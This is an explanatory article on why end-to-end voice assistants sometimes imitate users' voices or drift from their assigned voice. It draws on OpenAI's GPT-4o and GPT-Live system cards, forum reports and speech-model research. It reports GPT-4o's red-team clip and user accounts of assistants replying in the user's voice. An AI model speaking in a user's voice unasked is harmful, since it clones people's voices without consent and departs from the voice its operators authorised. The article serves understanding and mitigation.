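# Unintended imitation of users' voices and speaker drift in speech-output models

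## How does an end-to-end speech model get its voice?

Unintended voice imitation occurs when an AI voice assistant that should speak in one assigned voice starts, without being asked, to sound like the person it is talking to. OpenAI reported in August 2024 that GPT-4o, then its newest model for spoken conversation, had done this on rare occasions in testing. In speaker drift, a related failure, the assistant's voice moves gradually away from the one it started with. Both failures occur in end-to-end speech models, which take in audio and produce audio themselves. Older voice assistants could not take on a user's voice because of how they were built.

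### Three models in a row, or one

In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The text-to-speech program alone determines the assistant's voice. It receives only the text of the reply, and the language model receives only the transcript, so the sound of the user's voice does not affect the assistant's.

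*Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical delay of this arrangement at several seconds and notes that converting speech to text discards emotion, accent and background sounds. *RetroThinker* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds that the speaker's identity is lost too. These losses make the system a worse conversation partner, but they also happen to protect against unintended imitation of the user's voice.

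An end-to-end model takes in and produces audio without an intermediate transcript. In GPT-4o, one neural network processes all inputs and outputs, and OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives an average response time to audio of 320 milliseconds. The network that generates the assistant's voice therefore also receives the user's voice, including its pitch, timbre and accent.

Many designs fall between these two. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a language model works out the response and a separate module produces speech from the model's internal state. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni follows this pattern with its "Thinker" and "Talker". How much of the user's voice reaches the speech module depends on the particular system.

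### Cutting sound into tokens

A language model predicts the next item in a list of discrete symbols, but recorded sound is a stream of measurements, 24,000 per second at 24 kHz. A speech model therefore usually needs two extra parts, a tokenizer and a detokenizer. The tokenizer turns the recording into a much shorter list of symbols, the language model continues the list, and the detokenizer turns the new symbols back into sound. *AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind.

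Moshi, an open model from the Paris lab Kyutai, is a good example because its makers published the whole design. Its tokenizer and detokenizer form a neural codec, or learned compression program, called Mimi. Mimi cuts sound into 80-millisecond frames, 12.5 per second, and replaces the 1,920 measurements in each frame with eight whole numbers. These numbers are the audio tokens, and each is an index into a codebook, a learned table of 2,048 entries. Picking one entry out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a second of speech takes only 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits. But it also takes 100 audio tokens, whereas English text needs three or four for the same words.

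Seven of Mimi's eight codebooks form a chain of corrections. Mimi picks the entry in the first that is closest to the frame, then the entry in each later one that is closest to the remaining error, so the description gets finer at each step. Défossez and colleagues trained the remaining codebook, which is outside the chain, to match the output of WavLM, an existing speech-understanding model, so that the codebook's tokens would follow what someone is saying. Mimi rebuilds the sound by adding the output of this codebook to that of the chain. Researchers call the tokens from the WavLM-trained codebook "semantic" and those from the other seven "acoustic". Roughly, the semantic tokens carry the content, and the acoustic tokens carry the voice, the room and the microphone.

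The best direct evidence for that split comes from AudioLM, which used a different codec but the same two kinds of token. Borsos and colleagues kept the content tokens of a recording, discarded its acoustic tokens and had the model generate new ones. The words were mostly preserved, with a word error rate of 6.0% against 2.5% for the original recordings, but the voice usually changed. A classifier trained to distinguish 291 speakers identified the original one in only 3.2% of cases, where chance would be 0.3%. When the researchers instead gave the model three seconds of someone's speech with both kinds of token and had it generate the next seven, the classifier identified that speaker in the continuation 92.6% of the time.

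The split is not clean, though, and the evidence supports saying only that semantic tokens carry mostly content and acoustic tokens mostly voice. When Borsos and colleagues regenerated the acoustic tokens, rhythm and intonation barely changed, so the semantic tokens seem to carry some of a person's manner of speaking. *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026) indicates that Mimi's "semantic" tokens encode speech sounds more than meaning, so the name is somewhat misleading. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (2026) found that the acoustic codebooks tracked duration closely but not pitch.

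The language model is given tokens that carry the speaker's voice because tokens without it are poorly suited to natural speech. Lu and colleagues trace the first speech tokens to around 2020 and 2021; these kept what a speaker said but lost who was speaking. Codec tokens kept the voice but represented language poorly. When Borsos and colleagues trained a model on acoustic tokens alone and gave it a four-second prompt, it continued with the right voice and room acoustics but often babbled. Codecs like Mimi put both kinds of information into one stream, which made fluent end-to-end speech practical but also put a detailed description of every speaker's voice in the model's input.

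### Predicting the next frame

Moshi generates speech one frame at a time. A large network reads all the frames so far and condenses them into a single list of numbers. A smaller network uses that list to produce the tokens of the new frame one after another, each taking into account those already chosen for the same frame. Written out, the model estimates

P(token *k* of frame *s* | all tokens of frames 1 to *s* − 1, and tokens 1 to *k* − 1 of frame *s*).

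The model outputs a probability for each of the 2,048 entries in the relevant codebook. The software draws one entry at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the list and moves on to the next token. Moshi also generates a text token for its own speech at the start of each frame. This "inner monologue" keeps its sentences coherent. The acoustic tokens lag one frame behind the content tokens because this made the output more stable.

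The assistant's voice at any moment is whatever the latest acoustic tokens decode to. Those tokens depend on what the network learned in training and on the audio already in the list. This procedure has no voice setting like the one in a text-to-speech program.

Moshi gets its voice from training. For the last training stage, Défossez and colleagues generated more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation. They used a single actor's voice for Moshi's side throughout and a new random voice for the user's side in each example. The finished model needs no voice sample at the start of a call.

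Other models get their voice from a recording in their input. PersonaPlex (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026), which was built at NVIDIA on top of Moshi, can take on a voice that wasn't in its training data if it first receives a short recording of that voice. OpenAI combined the two approaches by post-training GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant answered in the voice of a sample placed in the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation.

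### What the model has in front of it during a call

The list of everything the model can consult when it picks the next token is its context. For PersonaPlex, Roy and colleagues describe the contents in order:

1. A voice sample, placed on the channel that will later hold the assistant's own speech. According to *DyaPlex* (2026), a later system built on PersonaPlex, the clip lasts about ten seconds.
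2. A written description of the role, such as a customer-service agent with a name and a price list. The assistant's audio channel stays silent here. The user's channel carries a plain 440 Hz tone during both of these opening parts.
3. The live conversation, in which the user's audio, the assistant's audio and the assistant's text all grow together.

Within a minute of conversation, a ten-second voice sample becomes a small part of the audio in the context. At Mimi's rate, the sample comes to 1,000 tokens, while a minute of conversation adds 6,000 tokens for the user's channel, 5,250 of them acoustic, and another 6,000 for the assistant's.

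The model takes the assistant's own past speech as input, along with the rest of the conversation. This is probably why, in OpenAI's interface for building voice applications, the developer picks one of several built-in voices at the start of a session and cannot change it once the model has produced any audio. Earlier speech in the old voice would still be in the input and could interfere with the new one.

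A model's context is also limited, and Moshi's holds 3,000 frames, or four minutes of audio. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Moshi and PersonaPlex with a sliding window of that length, so the oldest audio dropped out as new audio arrived. Two other models they tested, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat, kept accumulating context.

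### Taking turns, or listening and speaking at once

Speech models can arrange the user's and the assistant's audio in the context in different ways. A turn-based model waits for the user to finish before it answers. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode did this, using silence as its cue, so it could interrupt a user who paused to think. The natural layout for a turn-based model is a single sequence that alternates between user audio and assistant audio. Défossez and colleagues name SpeechGPT and Spectron among the earlier models that put both sides into one stream. In this layout, the user's voice is often the last thing in the context before the assistant begins to speak.

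A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. Moshi does this with parallel streams that fill 17 slots in every frame: one for Moshi's text, eight for its audio and eight for the user's audio. During training, the model learns to predict all 17. During a call, the software discards the predictions for the user's slots and fills them with the real incoming sound. When Moshi isn't speaking, its audio slots decode to near-silence. OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a full-duplex model, GPT-Live, in July 2026.

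Some full-duplex models do not use parallel streams. Lu and colleagues describe OmniFlatten, which interleaves the speech and text of both parties in one long sequence, and SyncLLM, which alternates between user and assistant in slices of 160 to 240 milliseconds. Parallel streams mark which sound belongs to whom, but they do not keep the user's voice out of the model's input. In Moshi, the same network reads both sides at every step.

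### Comparing voices by number

To measure whether a voice has changed or resembles someone else's, researchers use a speaker encoder, a separate network that turns a stretch of speech into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers representing who is speaking. Two clips of the same person should give embeddings that point in nearly the same direction, whatever the person says. Speaker similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their vector lengths.

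This invented example uses three numbers per embedding; real embeddings have far more. Suppose the assistant's opening voice has the embedding (3, 4, 0) and the user's voice has (0, 3, 4). Both have length 5. A later clip of the assistant has (4, 3, 0). Its similarity to the opening voice is (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96, so the voice has barely changed. In two other clips, something has gone wrong.

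| Later clip of the assistant | Embedding | Similarity to its opening voice | Similarity to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same voice as before | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Close to the user's voice | (0, 4, 3) | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Some third voice | (5, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The two faulty clips have different problems, but their similarity scores to the opening voice are close, at 0.64 and 0.60. Telling them apart requires comparing each clip with the user's voice as well.

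Two studies of real models reported similarity scores below 0.96. Kim and colleagues split the assistant's speech into chunks of about three seconds and compared each with an average embedding from the first minute of the same conversation. In the second minute, their four models averaged between 0.68 and 0.82. Roy and colleagues compared PersonaPlex's speech with the voice sample it had received and got 0.57, or 0.65 for the version they released, while four other models scored between 0.00 and 0.10 against the same samples. The two teams used different speaker encoders, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

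### Three failures that are easy to confuse

In user-voice imitation, the assistant speaks in a voice that resembles the user's. Showing that this has happened requires comparing the two voices, by ear or by embedding, and not just noticing that the assistant's voice is strange.

An abrupt switch to a third voice is a different fault. In an undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Voice setting not applied consistently despite correct session.update sequence*, a developer complained that gpt-realtime-mini sometimes answered in a male voice although the server had confirmed the voice called "marin". The developer suspected that the male voice was another of OpenAI's stock voices. This is one person's report, and the cause could just as easily be the surrounding software as the model. Going by the post, though, the model did not copy anyone's voice from the conversation. OpenAI made a similar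 distinction when it tested its voice safeguards for GPT-4o. The test material included samples in its other system voices and, as a separate item, clips where the model had used a voice from the prompt.

Speaker drift is gradual. Kim and colleagues observed it in simulated ten-minute conversations, where they compared the assistant's voice only with its own first minute. A falling score therefore means that the voice has changed, but not whether it is moving towards the user's voice, another speaker's or noise. If a drifting voice did end up close to the user's, it would count as both speaker drift and unintended imitation, but establishing that would require comparing it with the user's own speech.

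## What did OpenAI report about GPT-4o, and what has been reported since?

The best-documented case of user-voice imitation is a short recording from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o. In the system card of 8 August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had observed "rare instances" in which the model unintentionally produced speech emulating the user's voice. The web version of the card includes a clip of one. According to the caption, the model "outbursts 'No!'" and then begins "continuing the sentence in a similar sounding voice to the red teamer's ...". A red teamer is someone who deliberately tries to make a system misbehave, usually before release. Laptop Mag's *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature* describes hearing a male assistant voice shift mid-answer to a cloned version of the user's.

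The voice in the clip changes suddenly, so this was not speaker drift. The evidence for the resemblance to the user's voice is what listeners hear, and OpenAI published no speaker similarity score for the clip. OpenAI's wording, "similar sounding", is more cautious than Laptop Mag's.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

More than 100 people from outside the company tested successive versions of GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. Between them they spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. OpenAI divided the work into four phases:

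| Phase | Red teamers | Version of the model | Type of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, still in development | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards | Single exchanges and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates, with improved safeguards | Longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the iPhone app | Longer conversations in real time |

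OpenAI calls the imitation "rare" but does not say how many times it happened or how many conversations the testers held, so the rate could be one conversation in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. It also does not say which phase of testing the clip comes from. Imitation by an unfinished model in March would be less worrying than imitation by a release candidate in June. OpenAI did write that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model", so training had not removed the problem by the time the system card came out. The company relied on an output classifier to end the conversation when it happened.

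Most of OpenAI's automated tests could not have detected an unexpected voice, because they graded only the text of GPT-4o's replies. The company took existing written test questions, converted them to speech with its text-to-speech system, Voice Engine, and played them to the model. OpenAI acknowledged that some faults, including an unexpected voice, would not show up in a transcript. It also warned that synthetic questions might not reproduce the background noise and overlapping speech of real use.

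OpenAI examined the audio itself when it tested the output classifier. Those tests measured how reliably the classifier detects a wrong voice, not how often GPT-4o produces one.

### Was noise the cause?

In August 2024, reporters speculated about the cause. heise's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* noted that OpenAI gave no reason for the case in the clip, and that the technology site Ars Technica suspected background noise. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Went Rogue, Spoke In People's Voices Without Their Permission* compared the failure to prompt injection, an attack in which something in the user's input overrides the developer's instructions. The reporters suggested that noise had accidentally made the model follow the user's audio instead of the authorised voice sample in the system message, but they had no experiment to support this.

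OpenAI also has some evidence that points to noise, which it reports in a footnote near the end of the card's web version. It had correlated some instances with short, often inaudible messages from users, and says these often come from people who are in noisy places, such as drivers using the model hands-free, or who need to cough. OpenAI adds that real-time voice conversations have more turns than text chats and that these turns are more often cut off or malformed. The PDF of the card, which has the same date, includes neither this footnote nor the clip's caption in its account of the problem, so it gives readers no hint of a cause.

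The footnote makes the noise explanation more credible but doesn't establish it. OpenAI applies it to only "some" instances, gives no numbers and does not say whether the published clip is one of them. The trigger also differs slightly from the one in press reports. Reporters describe noise as acting like an accidental instruction, while OpenAI describes a user turn with almost nothing intelligible in it, which noise is one of several ways to produce. Testing the model on many near-silent turns and many noisy ones would help distinguish between the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such experiment in the card.

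OpenAI also mentions anecdotal evidence from the same tests that background noise, echoes, poor-quality audio and interruptions while the model was speaking made its safety behaviour in general less robust.

OpenAI reported that its safeguards may cut off too many legitimate conversations in languages other than English. Heise wrote that the risk of imitation is higher in those languages, which seems to be a misreading of OpenAI's report.

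### Reports of imitation in released products

At least two people say that the released version of ChatGPT's voice mode has imitated their voices. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Advanced voice mode cloned my voice and replied to itself as me*, one user reported that the assistant answered in the user's voice, and claimed to have a recording in which this happens after a minute and a half. The user remembered reading about the problem in testing "some months ago", so the post probably dates from late 2024 or later. A second person replied that the assistant had just "repeated something back in my voice that I didn't say".

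If the second person's remark is accurate, it counts against the obvious innocent explanation, which is that the app played back the user's recorded speech. An echo can't contain words that the user never spoke. The assistant had apparently told the first user that it writes text and then passes it to a text-to-speech program, and the user thought the glitch proved this wrong. That reasoning is sound if the recording is genuine, since such a system could not have copied the user's voice. A genuine recording would also mean that OpenAI's safeguards did not always stop the imitation before the user heard it.

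There is weaker evidence of a similar incident with Google's assistant. *Gemini's Voice Glitch*, a post on the blog of the software vendor Workalizer, retells a message from Google's support forum. According to the post, a user was in Gemini's voice mode when its voice abruptly became a replica of their own, while spaces went missing from the text on the screen. The account is second-hand, and the startled user may have overestimated how closely the voice matched theirs.

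### Reports of other voice changes

Other complaints describe a change of voice but give no sign that the new voice resembled the user's. Several come from developers who use the Realtime API, OpenAI's interface for building voice applications. In the forum thread *Realtime API*, a developer using two December 2024 preview models for answers in Hindi reported that the pitch changed within a single answer. The first ten words might be in one pitch and the next thirty in another, and sometimes a female voice became male.

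Complaints continued with later models. In the thread *Realtime API 1.5*, a developer described changes in tone and accent mid-conversation, including a female voice that suddenly became more masculine. The delivery also changed after the model used an outside tool, with a relaxed, humorous assistant starting to sound like a newsreader. The thread includes a report that the same thing seems to happen with the newer Realtime 2.

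Participants in that thread looked for a cause but did not find one. One complained that developers can no longer set the model's temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, so it could plausibly make a voice less steady, but OpenAI does not reveal the value it uses. Another participant pointed to an older thread in which a developer had found that the model follows instructions less reliably when a conversation is too long for its context. That developer then replied that this was not the explanation for Realtime 1.5 or 2.

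The choice of preset voice may also affect consistency. According to *Ballad voice inconsistent tone/personality changes in Realtime API (mini)*, a company with a telephone voicebot found that OpenAI's "Ballad" voice shifted between warm and flat, both within and between calls, with unchanged settings. "Alloy" and "Echo" seemed more consistent in the same product.

Google's models have drawn similar complaints. A developer working in Turkish reported, in *Turkish voice degrades to robotic tone in 12-2025 model*, that a Gemini 2.5 model with native audio began naturally but suffered "severe speaker drift" after three or four sentences and turned mechanical and raspy. This fits the definition of speaker drift used here, not imitation of the user's voice, and it happened much faster than the minutes-long decline that Kim and colleagues measured. With a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the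 same developer complained of mispronunciations and skipped words instead.

OpenAI has confirmed some instability like the preset-voice drift that developers describe, though in a closely related product, ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. In its *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 June 2025, the company warned that an upgrade to this mode could cause "unexpected variations in tone and pitch", more noticeably with certain voices. It added that the model still, on rare occasions, produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. The upgrade reached free users that July. The entry does not mention imitation of the user.

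### What such reports can show

A forum post with a recording can show that a failure happens in a released product and suggest conditions worth testing, such as a particular language or voice. It is much less useful for finding the cause. In *Advanced Voice Mode Bug*, for instance, a ChatGPT user reported speech that grew steadily faster and higher in pitch on an iPhone, a Mac and a Windows computer. Speed and pitch rise together when a player runs a recording too fast, so the model may have produced normal audio that the app played back incorrectly.

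Even when a model really does change speaker, it may not be imitating the user. A developer reported in *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS Preview* that one request could produce what sounded like a different person, with another timbre, pitch and apparent age, and the next could be close to the original voice. That model converts text to speech, so it had no user's voice to copy. The developer reached it through another company's software, which could also have been at fault. The same kinds of fault could change an end-to-end model's voice.

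The posts also don't show how common imitation is. According to OpenAI, more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, though this figure includes people who only dictate text. If one in a million of them heard ChatGPT imitate their voice each week, there would be 150 cases a week, and most of those people would probably never write about it on a developer forum. A handful of posts over two years is consistent with that rate or with one a hundred times lower.

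### What OpenAI reported about GPT-Live

The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published in July 2026, was OpenAI's next detailed account of a ChatGPT voice model's safety that was relevant to imitation. Internal and external red teamers tested the model in several languages without system-level safeguards, so no separate program could catch a bad output. They first tested a version with no safety training, to see how it behaved, and then completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved the model. The tests included impersonation, scams, speaker identification and altered or disturbed audio.

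OpenAI used the early rounds to decide where to concentrate its work, mainly on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. Voice cloning and impersonation were among the areas that it found "policy-compliant by default". This is encouraging because it suggests that GPT-Live itself tends not to copy voices. In that respect, the result is stronger than the assurances about GPT-4o, which depended heavily on the classifier.

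The result may not cover the failure in the GPT-4o clip, though, because "voice cloning" and "impersonation" normally refer to something a user asks for. A model could refuse every such request and still imitate the user's voice unasked, as GPT-4o did in the clip. OpenAI does not say whether the red teamers looked for unrequested imitation, how many people took part, or how many conversations they held. It also gives no figure for unrequested imitation. The numerical results in the card concern disallowed content, such as sexual material, not the identity of the voice.

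OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that GPT-Live uses predefined voices and has safeguards against imitating a real person's voice, but it did not describe the safeguards. On 31 July 2026 the company added an audio watermark, SynthID, to supported GPT-Live recordings. The watermark helps people identify a recording afterwards as coming from OpenAI's system, but it does not keep the assistant in its assigned voice during a call.

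GPT-Live's design may have removed one of the suspected triggers. According to OpenAI, Advanced Voice Mode could mistake background noise for the end of a user's turn. It would then have had to answer a fragment, much like the short and malformed messages in the GPT-4o footnote. GPT-Live can stay silent after a cough, so it should have to answer fewer fragments. This is an inference from the design, and neither the announcement nor the system card includes a test of it. OpenAI expanded the set of permitted voices with GPT-Live-1.1 on 15 October 2026, adding voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish, and one more for English.

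## Why would a model that predicts audio continue in the user's voice?

OpenAI has not said why GPT-4o imitated its testers, but the way such models learn suggests an answer. In a recording of people talking, the next moment of sound usually comes from someone who has already spoken. To predict that sound well, a model has to pick up who is speaking and how that voice will sound a moment later. An end-to-end voice assistant starts out as this kind of predictor, and its developers then train it to produce only one side of the conversation. If the later training fails for a moment, the model may still continue the conversation plausibly, but in the user's voice instead of its own.

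### Predicting the speaker to predict the sound

During training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the network to make the token that came next more probable. The error on that token is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 50% means an error of 1 bit, and 1% means 6.6 bits.

A model needs to recognise the speaker to predict audio with low error. Suppose that fifty people speak equally often in the training data, and that half of each person's tokens are one particular token that nobody else uses. A model that ignores who is speaking can give that token a probability of only 1/50 × 1/2 = 1%, for an error of 6.6 bits, while one that has recognised the speaker can give it 50%, for an error of 1 bit. Real voices overlap far more, so the reduction in error is smaller, but it occurs in almost every frame of every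 recording. Training therefore favours networks that track voices, even though nobody labels the speakers or asks the model to copy them.

The prediction can be written as a mixture over speakers:

p(next | past) = Σₛ p(s | past) × p(next | s, past)

Here *s* ranges over everyone who might be speaking, including people not yet heard. The first factor is the probability that *s* is the one talking now, which determines whether the model will produce the user's voice. The second is the probability of the next sound if *s* is talking, which determines whether the model is able to produce that voice at all. The equation follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any good predictor, whether or not the network has separate parts for the two factors.

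A model that always continued the last voice it received would answer every question in the user's voice, because the user has always just spoken. Assistants don't do this because models also learn from recorded conversations that people take turns. An explanation of unintended imitation must show why the probability a model gives to the user's voice occasionally rises during the assistant's turn.

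### Copying a voice from three seconds of audio

There is good evidence that audio models can continue a speaker's voice. As described earlier, AudioLM kept the speaker of a three-second recording in more than nine out of ten continuations. Borsos and colleagues also played 100 ten-second clips to ten listeners. Half were real recordings, and the other half switched to AudioLM's continuation after three seconds. The listeners correctly judged which kind they were hearing 51.2% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. When AudioLM received no recording, it generated speech in a different voice from one sample to the next. In terms of the mixture, the weight is spread over many speakers when the model has no earlier audio, and three seconds of speech are enough to put nearly all of it on one speaker.

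The text-to-speech system VALL-E shows that this ability needs no special training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, trained it on 60,000 hours of audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. To have it read a text in a new voice, they supplied the text and three seconds of speech from someone who was not in the training data. Of VALL-E's two networks, the one that generates the first and most important codebook learned only to predict the next token, and nothing in its training marked where a voice sample ended and new speech began. Any audio in the context therefore acts as a voice sample for whatever follows.

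With the three-second recording, VALL-E's output had a speaker similarity of 0.585 to the target voice, compared with an average of 0.754 between two real recordings of the same person. When Wang and colleagues withheld the recording from the first network, similarity fell to 0.236, even though the second network, which fills in the finer codebooks, still received it. VALL-E also reproduced the echo of the room and the speaker's emotion, so the "speaker" in the mixture stands for a person in a particular setting and mood. Longer recordings generally gave closer copies, and a user who talks to an assistant for a few minutes supplies far more than three seconds of audio.

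*Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) describes next-token prediction as a popular approach to text-to-speech and VALL-E as its pioneer. Later systems copy voices better, and VALL-E's successor, *VALL-E 2* (2024), matched human speech in its developers' tests.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-Audio* (2025), a later general audio model trained on more than 100 million hours of sound, can continue a short recording with the same voice, rhythm and background noise. It can also generate debates between several people and convert one voice into another from examples. To test voice conversion, the developers put 16 pairs of recordings in the model's context, each with person A and then person B saying the same words, followed by a new sentence from A. The model repeated the new sentence in B's voice. According to Xiaomi, the training data did not include this task, and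 the ability appeared abruptly after about 0.7 trillion tokens of training.

In this test, the model produces B's voice even though the last voice in the context is A's, because it has inferred from the pattern of earlier recordings whose voice should come next. The same ability should normally help an assistant keep its own voice, since every earlier exchange in a call shows the assistant speaking after the user. Relying on this pattern may also be a weakness, because the model has less evidence of whose voice should come next when a call departs from it, for example when the user's turn contains only a cough.

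AudioLM and VALL-E learned from audiobooks, in which a short clip nearly always has a single reader. Their results are strong evidence that a model learns to copy voices by learning to predict audio, but they offer little evidence of how a model selects between two speakers' voices in a conversation.

### Do models find a consistent speaker more probable?

*Salmon* (Maimon, Roth and Adi, 2024) tested the choice of speaker more directly. Its benchmark, SALMon, includes a speaker-consistency test built from roughly six-second recordings of 105 people. Each recording has a second version in which another person takes over partway through and finishes the same sentence. A model passes if it gives the original a higher probability than the altered version, so guessing scores 50%.

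The best model in the original study, pGSLM, scored 83.0%, compared with 91.5% for human listeners. A speech recogniser combined with a text model scored 52.2%, roughly as expected, because both versions have the same transcript. Size made little difference within the TWIST family of models. The smallest scored 69.5%, and the largest, with 20 times as many parameters, scored 71.0%.

SALMon is still in use, for instance in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026), but its scoring method probably understates what good models can do. Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation*, point out that the method averages over all the tokens in a recording, although only a few reveal the change of speaker. Llama-Mimi, which uses the same codec as Moshi, scored 85.5% with the original method. It scored between 91.2%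 and 98.0% with four alternatives that correct for this in different ways, which is about as well as people do or better.

Hsu and colleagues also had the models generate speech, and checked whether each continuation sounded closer to the original speaker or to the substitute. Llama-Mimi's continuations were closer to the original speaker 90% of the time. For the TWIST models the figure was only 53% to 55%, although they had often detected the change of speaker in recordings. Their tokens retain some information about who is speaking, but too little to reproduce the voice.

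The most relevant result is that, in the better models, the prediction error jumped when the speaker changed and soon came back down. The mixture predicts this pattern. If the new speaker had a weight of 1% before the change, the change adds at most 6.6 bits of error. The weight then moves to the new speaker, whose voice is as easy to predict as the old one. The researchers spliced these recordings together, so an audible join could account for part of the jump. But the quick recovery suggests that models adapt to a new speaker within a fraction of a second.

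Because the model tends to keep the speaker consistent, it should rarely slip from the assistant's voice into the user's in the middle of a sentence. Once it has slipped, the same tendency makes it more likely to continue in the user's voice.

### How one stray sound can become a whole sentence

The numbers in the following example are invented, but they show how a slip could sustain itself. Suppose the assistant is partway through a reply, and the model gives a probability of 1% to the user being the next to speak. The sampler, which draws each token at random, then happens to produce a burst such as "No!". Assume that a burst like this is 20 times likelier as an interjection by the user than as part of the assistant's reply. Assume too that each further frame in the user's voice is 10 times likelier if the user is speaking. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by these factors:

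| What the context now contains | Odds, user to assistant | Probability that the user is speaking |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's reply so far | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| The burst "No!" | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| One more frame, in the user's voice | 200 to 99 | 67% |
| A second such frame | 2,000 to 99 | 95% |

A slip into the user's voice reinforces itself because the model's output becomes its input. In the training recordings, a frame in the user's voice was good evidence that the user was speaking. During a call, the model may produce such a frame by chance when sampling, but the frame affects the next prediction in much the same way. Such slips are plausible because sampling regularly changes how a sentence sounds. When Wang and colleagues ran VALL-E twice with the same text and voice sample, the two versions differed in pace and emphasis.

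The model would still return to the assistant's voice after most slips. After the burst, the assistant is still about five times as likely as the user to be the speaker, and a frame in the assistant's voice would raise those odds. Sampling from a mixture step by step gives the same results as picking a speaker at the start and keeping that speaker throughout. So of 100 calls that reached the burst, about 17 would continue in the user's voice and 83 would return to the assistant's.

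A lower starting probability makes slips rarer but hardly less stable. If the probability of the user's voice starts at one in a million, the burst raises it to only one in 50,000. Five frames in the user's voice, or 0.4 seconds at Moshi's frame rate, then raise it to 67%. This probably overstates the speed, because it treats each frame as fresh evidence at 10 to 1, while neighbouring frames carry much of the same information. Even so, the process would take seconds at most, whereas speaker drift builds up over minutes.

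### When the model misses the end of its turn

A model could also produce the user's voice without any stray sound. A turn-based assistant normally ends its reply by generating a special end-of-turn token, after which the software stops sampling and waits for the user. But this token is sampled like any other, so it may not be drawn. If generation continues after a finished reply, the most natural continuation is the user's answer. The model may then generate the user's next turn, in the user's voice and with words the user could plausibly say. This could be quite an accurate prediction of the conversation, but the software wrongly plays it as the assistant's speech.

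OpenAI has not published how GPT-4o marks the end of a turn, so applying this explanation to GPT-4o is an inference from how chat models usually work. At least one speech model, Moshi, can generate both sides of a conversation. Défossez and colleagues first trained it on seven million hours of audio with all speakers in a single stream. They later tested the finished model by having it generate whole simulated conversations, using its predictions of the user's audio, which the software discards during a call.

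The forum report of ChatGPT replying to itself in the user's voice fits a missed end of turn particularly well, since an assistant that went on to generate the user's next turn would seem to answer itself in that voice.

### Text chatbots confuse roles too

Text-only chatbots have made a similar mistake. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) studied BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, in a fantasy role-playing game where each side plays a character. In one conversation, the chatbot was playing a guest talking to a thief, and it said, "I am your thief!" For the last word, the model gave "thief" a probability of 39% and "guest" 23%.

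Human judges found that BlenderBot mistook its identity in 6.45% of its messages, compared with 1.34% for human players. These mistakes affected 35.1% of its conversations. Losing the description of its character from its 128-token context does not seem to have been the main cause, because the rate rose slightly to 7.35% when the researchers extended the context to 1,024 tokens, enough to keep the whole description. A separate classifier, trained to tell which of the two characters was speaking, was right about 90% of the time, which suggests that the text usually contained enough information to keep the roles apart but BlenderBot did not always use it.

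BlenderBot's errors make this explanation for voice imitation more plausible, because it was also trained on conversations and began to speak as the other participant. It took on its partner's identity within its own messages, which is closer to a voice change in the middle of a reply than to a missed end of turn. Its error rates can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4o would imitate a user. BlenderBot is a small model from 2020, and a single wrong word is enough to confuse two characters, whereas an audible imitation requires many tokens that all fit the same voice.

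### How well does the explanation fit the evidence?

If the explanation is right, post-training should make imitation rarer without removing the ability behind it. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is consistent with this, because the weakness remained after post-training on the assigned voice. On the mixture account, the training lowered the probability that the user speaks during the assistant's turn. It could hardly have removed the ability to copy a voice from the context, because GPT-4o needs that ability to follow its voice sample. The system card describes generating ChatGPT's voices as a legitimate use of the same ability that could be misused for impersonation.

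Moshi does not need to copy a voice from a sample, so its developers could train it more directly not to speak in other voices. Défossez and colleagues report that using one actor's voice throughout the last training stage was enough to keep Moshi in that voice almost always.

The explanation also predicts less imitation in models with parallel streams, such as Moshi, where a sound's slot identifies its speaker. There is little reason to attribute a stray "No!" in the assistant's slots to the user, whose interjections arrive in other slots. The factor of 20 in the worked example would shrink towards 1. The model also has no end of turn to miss, since both streams run all the time. Some risk remains, because Moshi's network receives the user's voice and learned in its first training stage to continue any voice.

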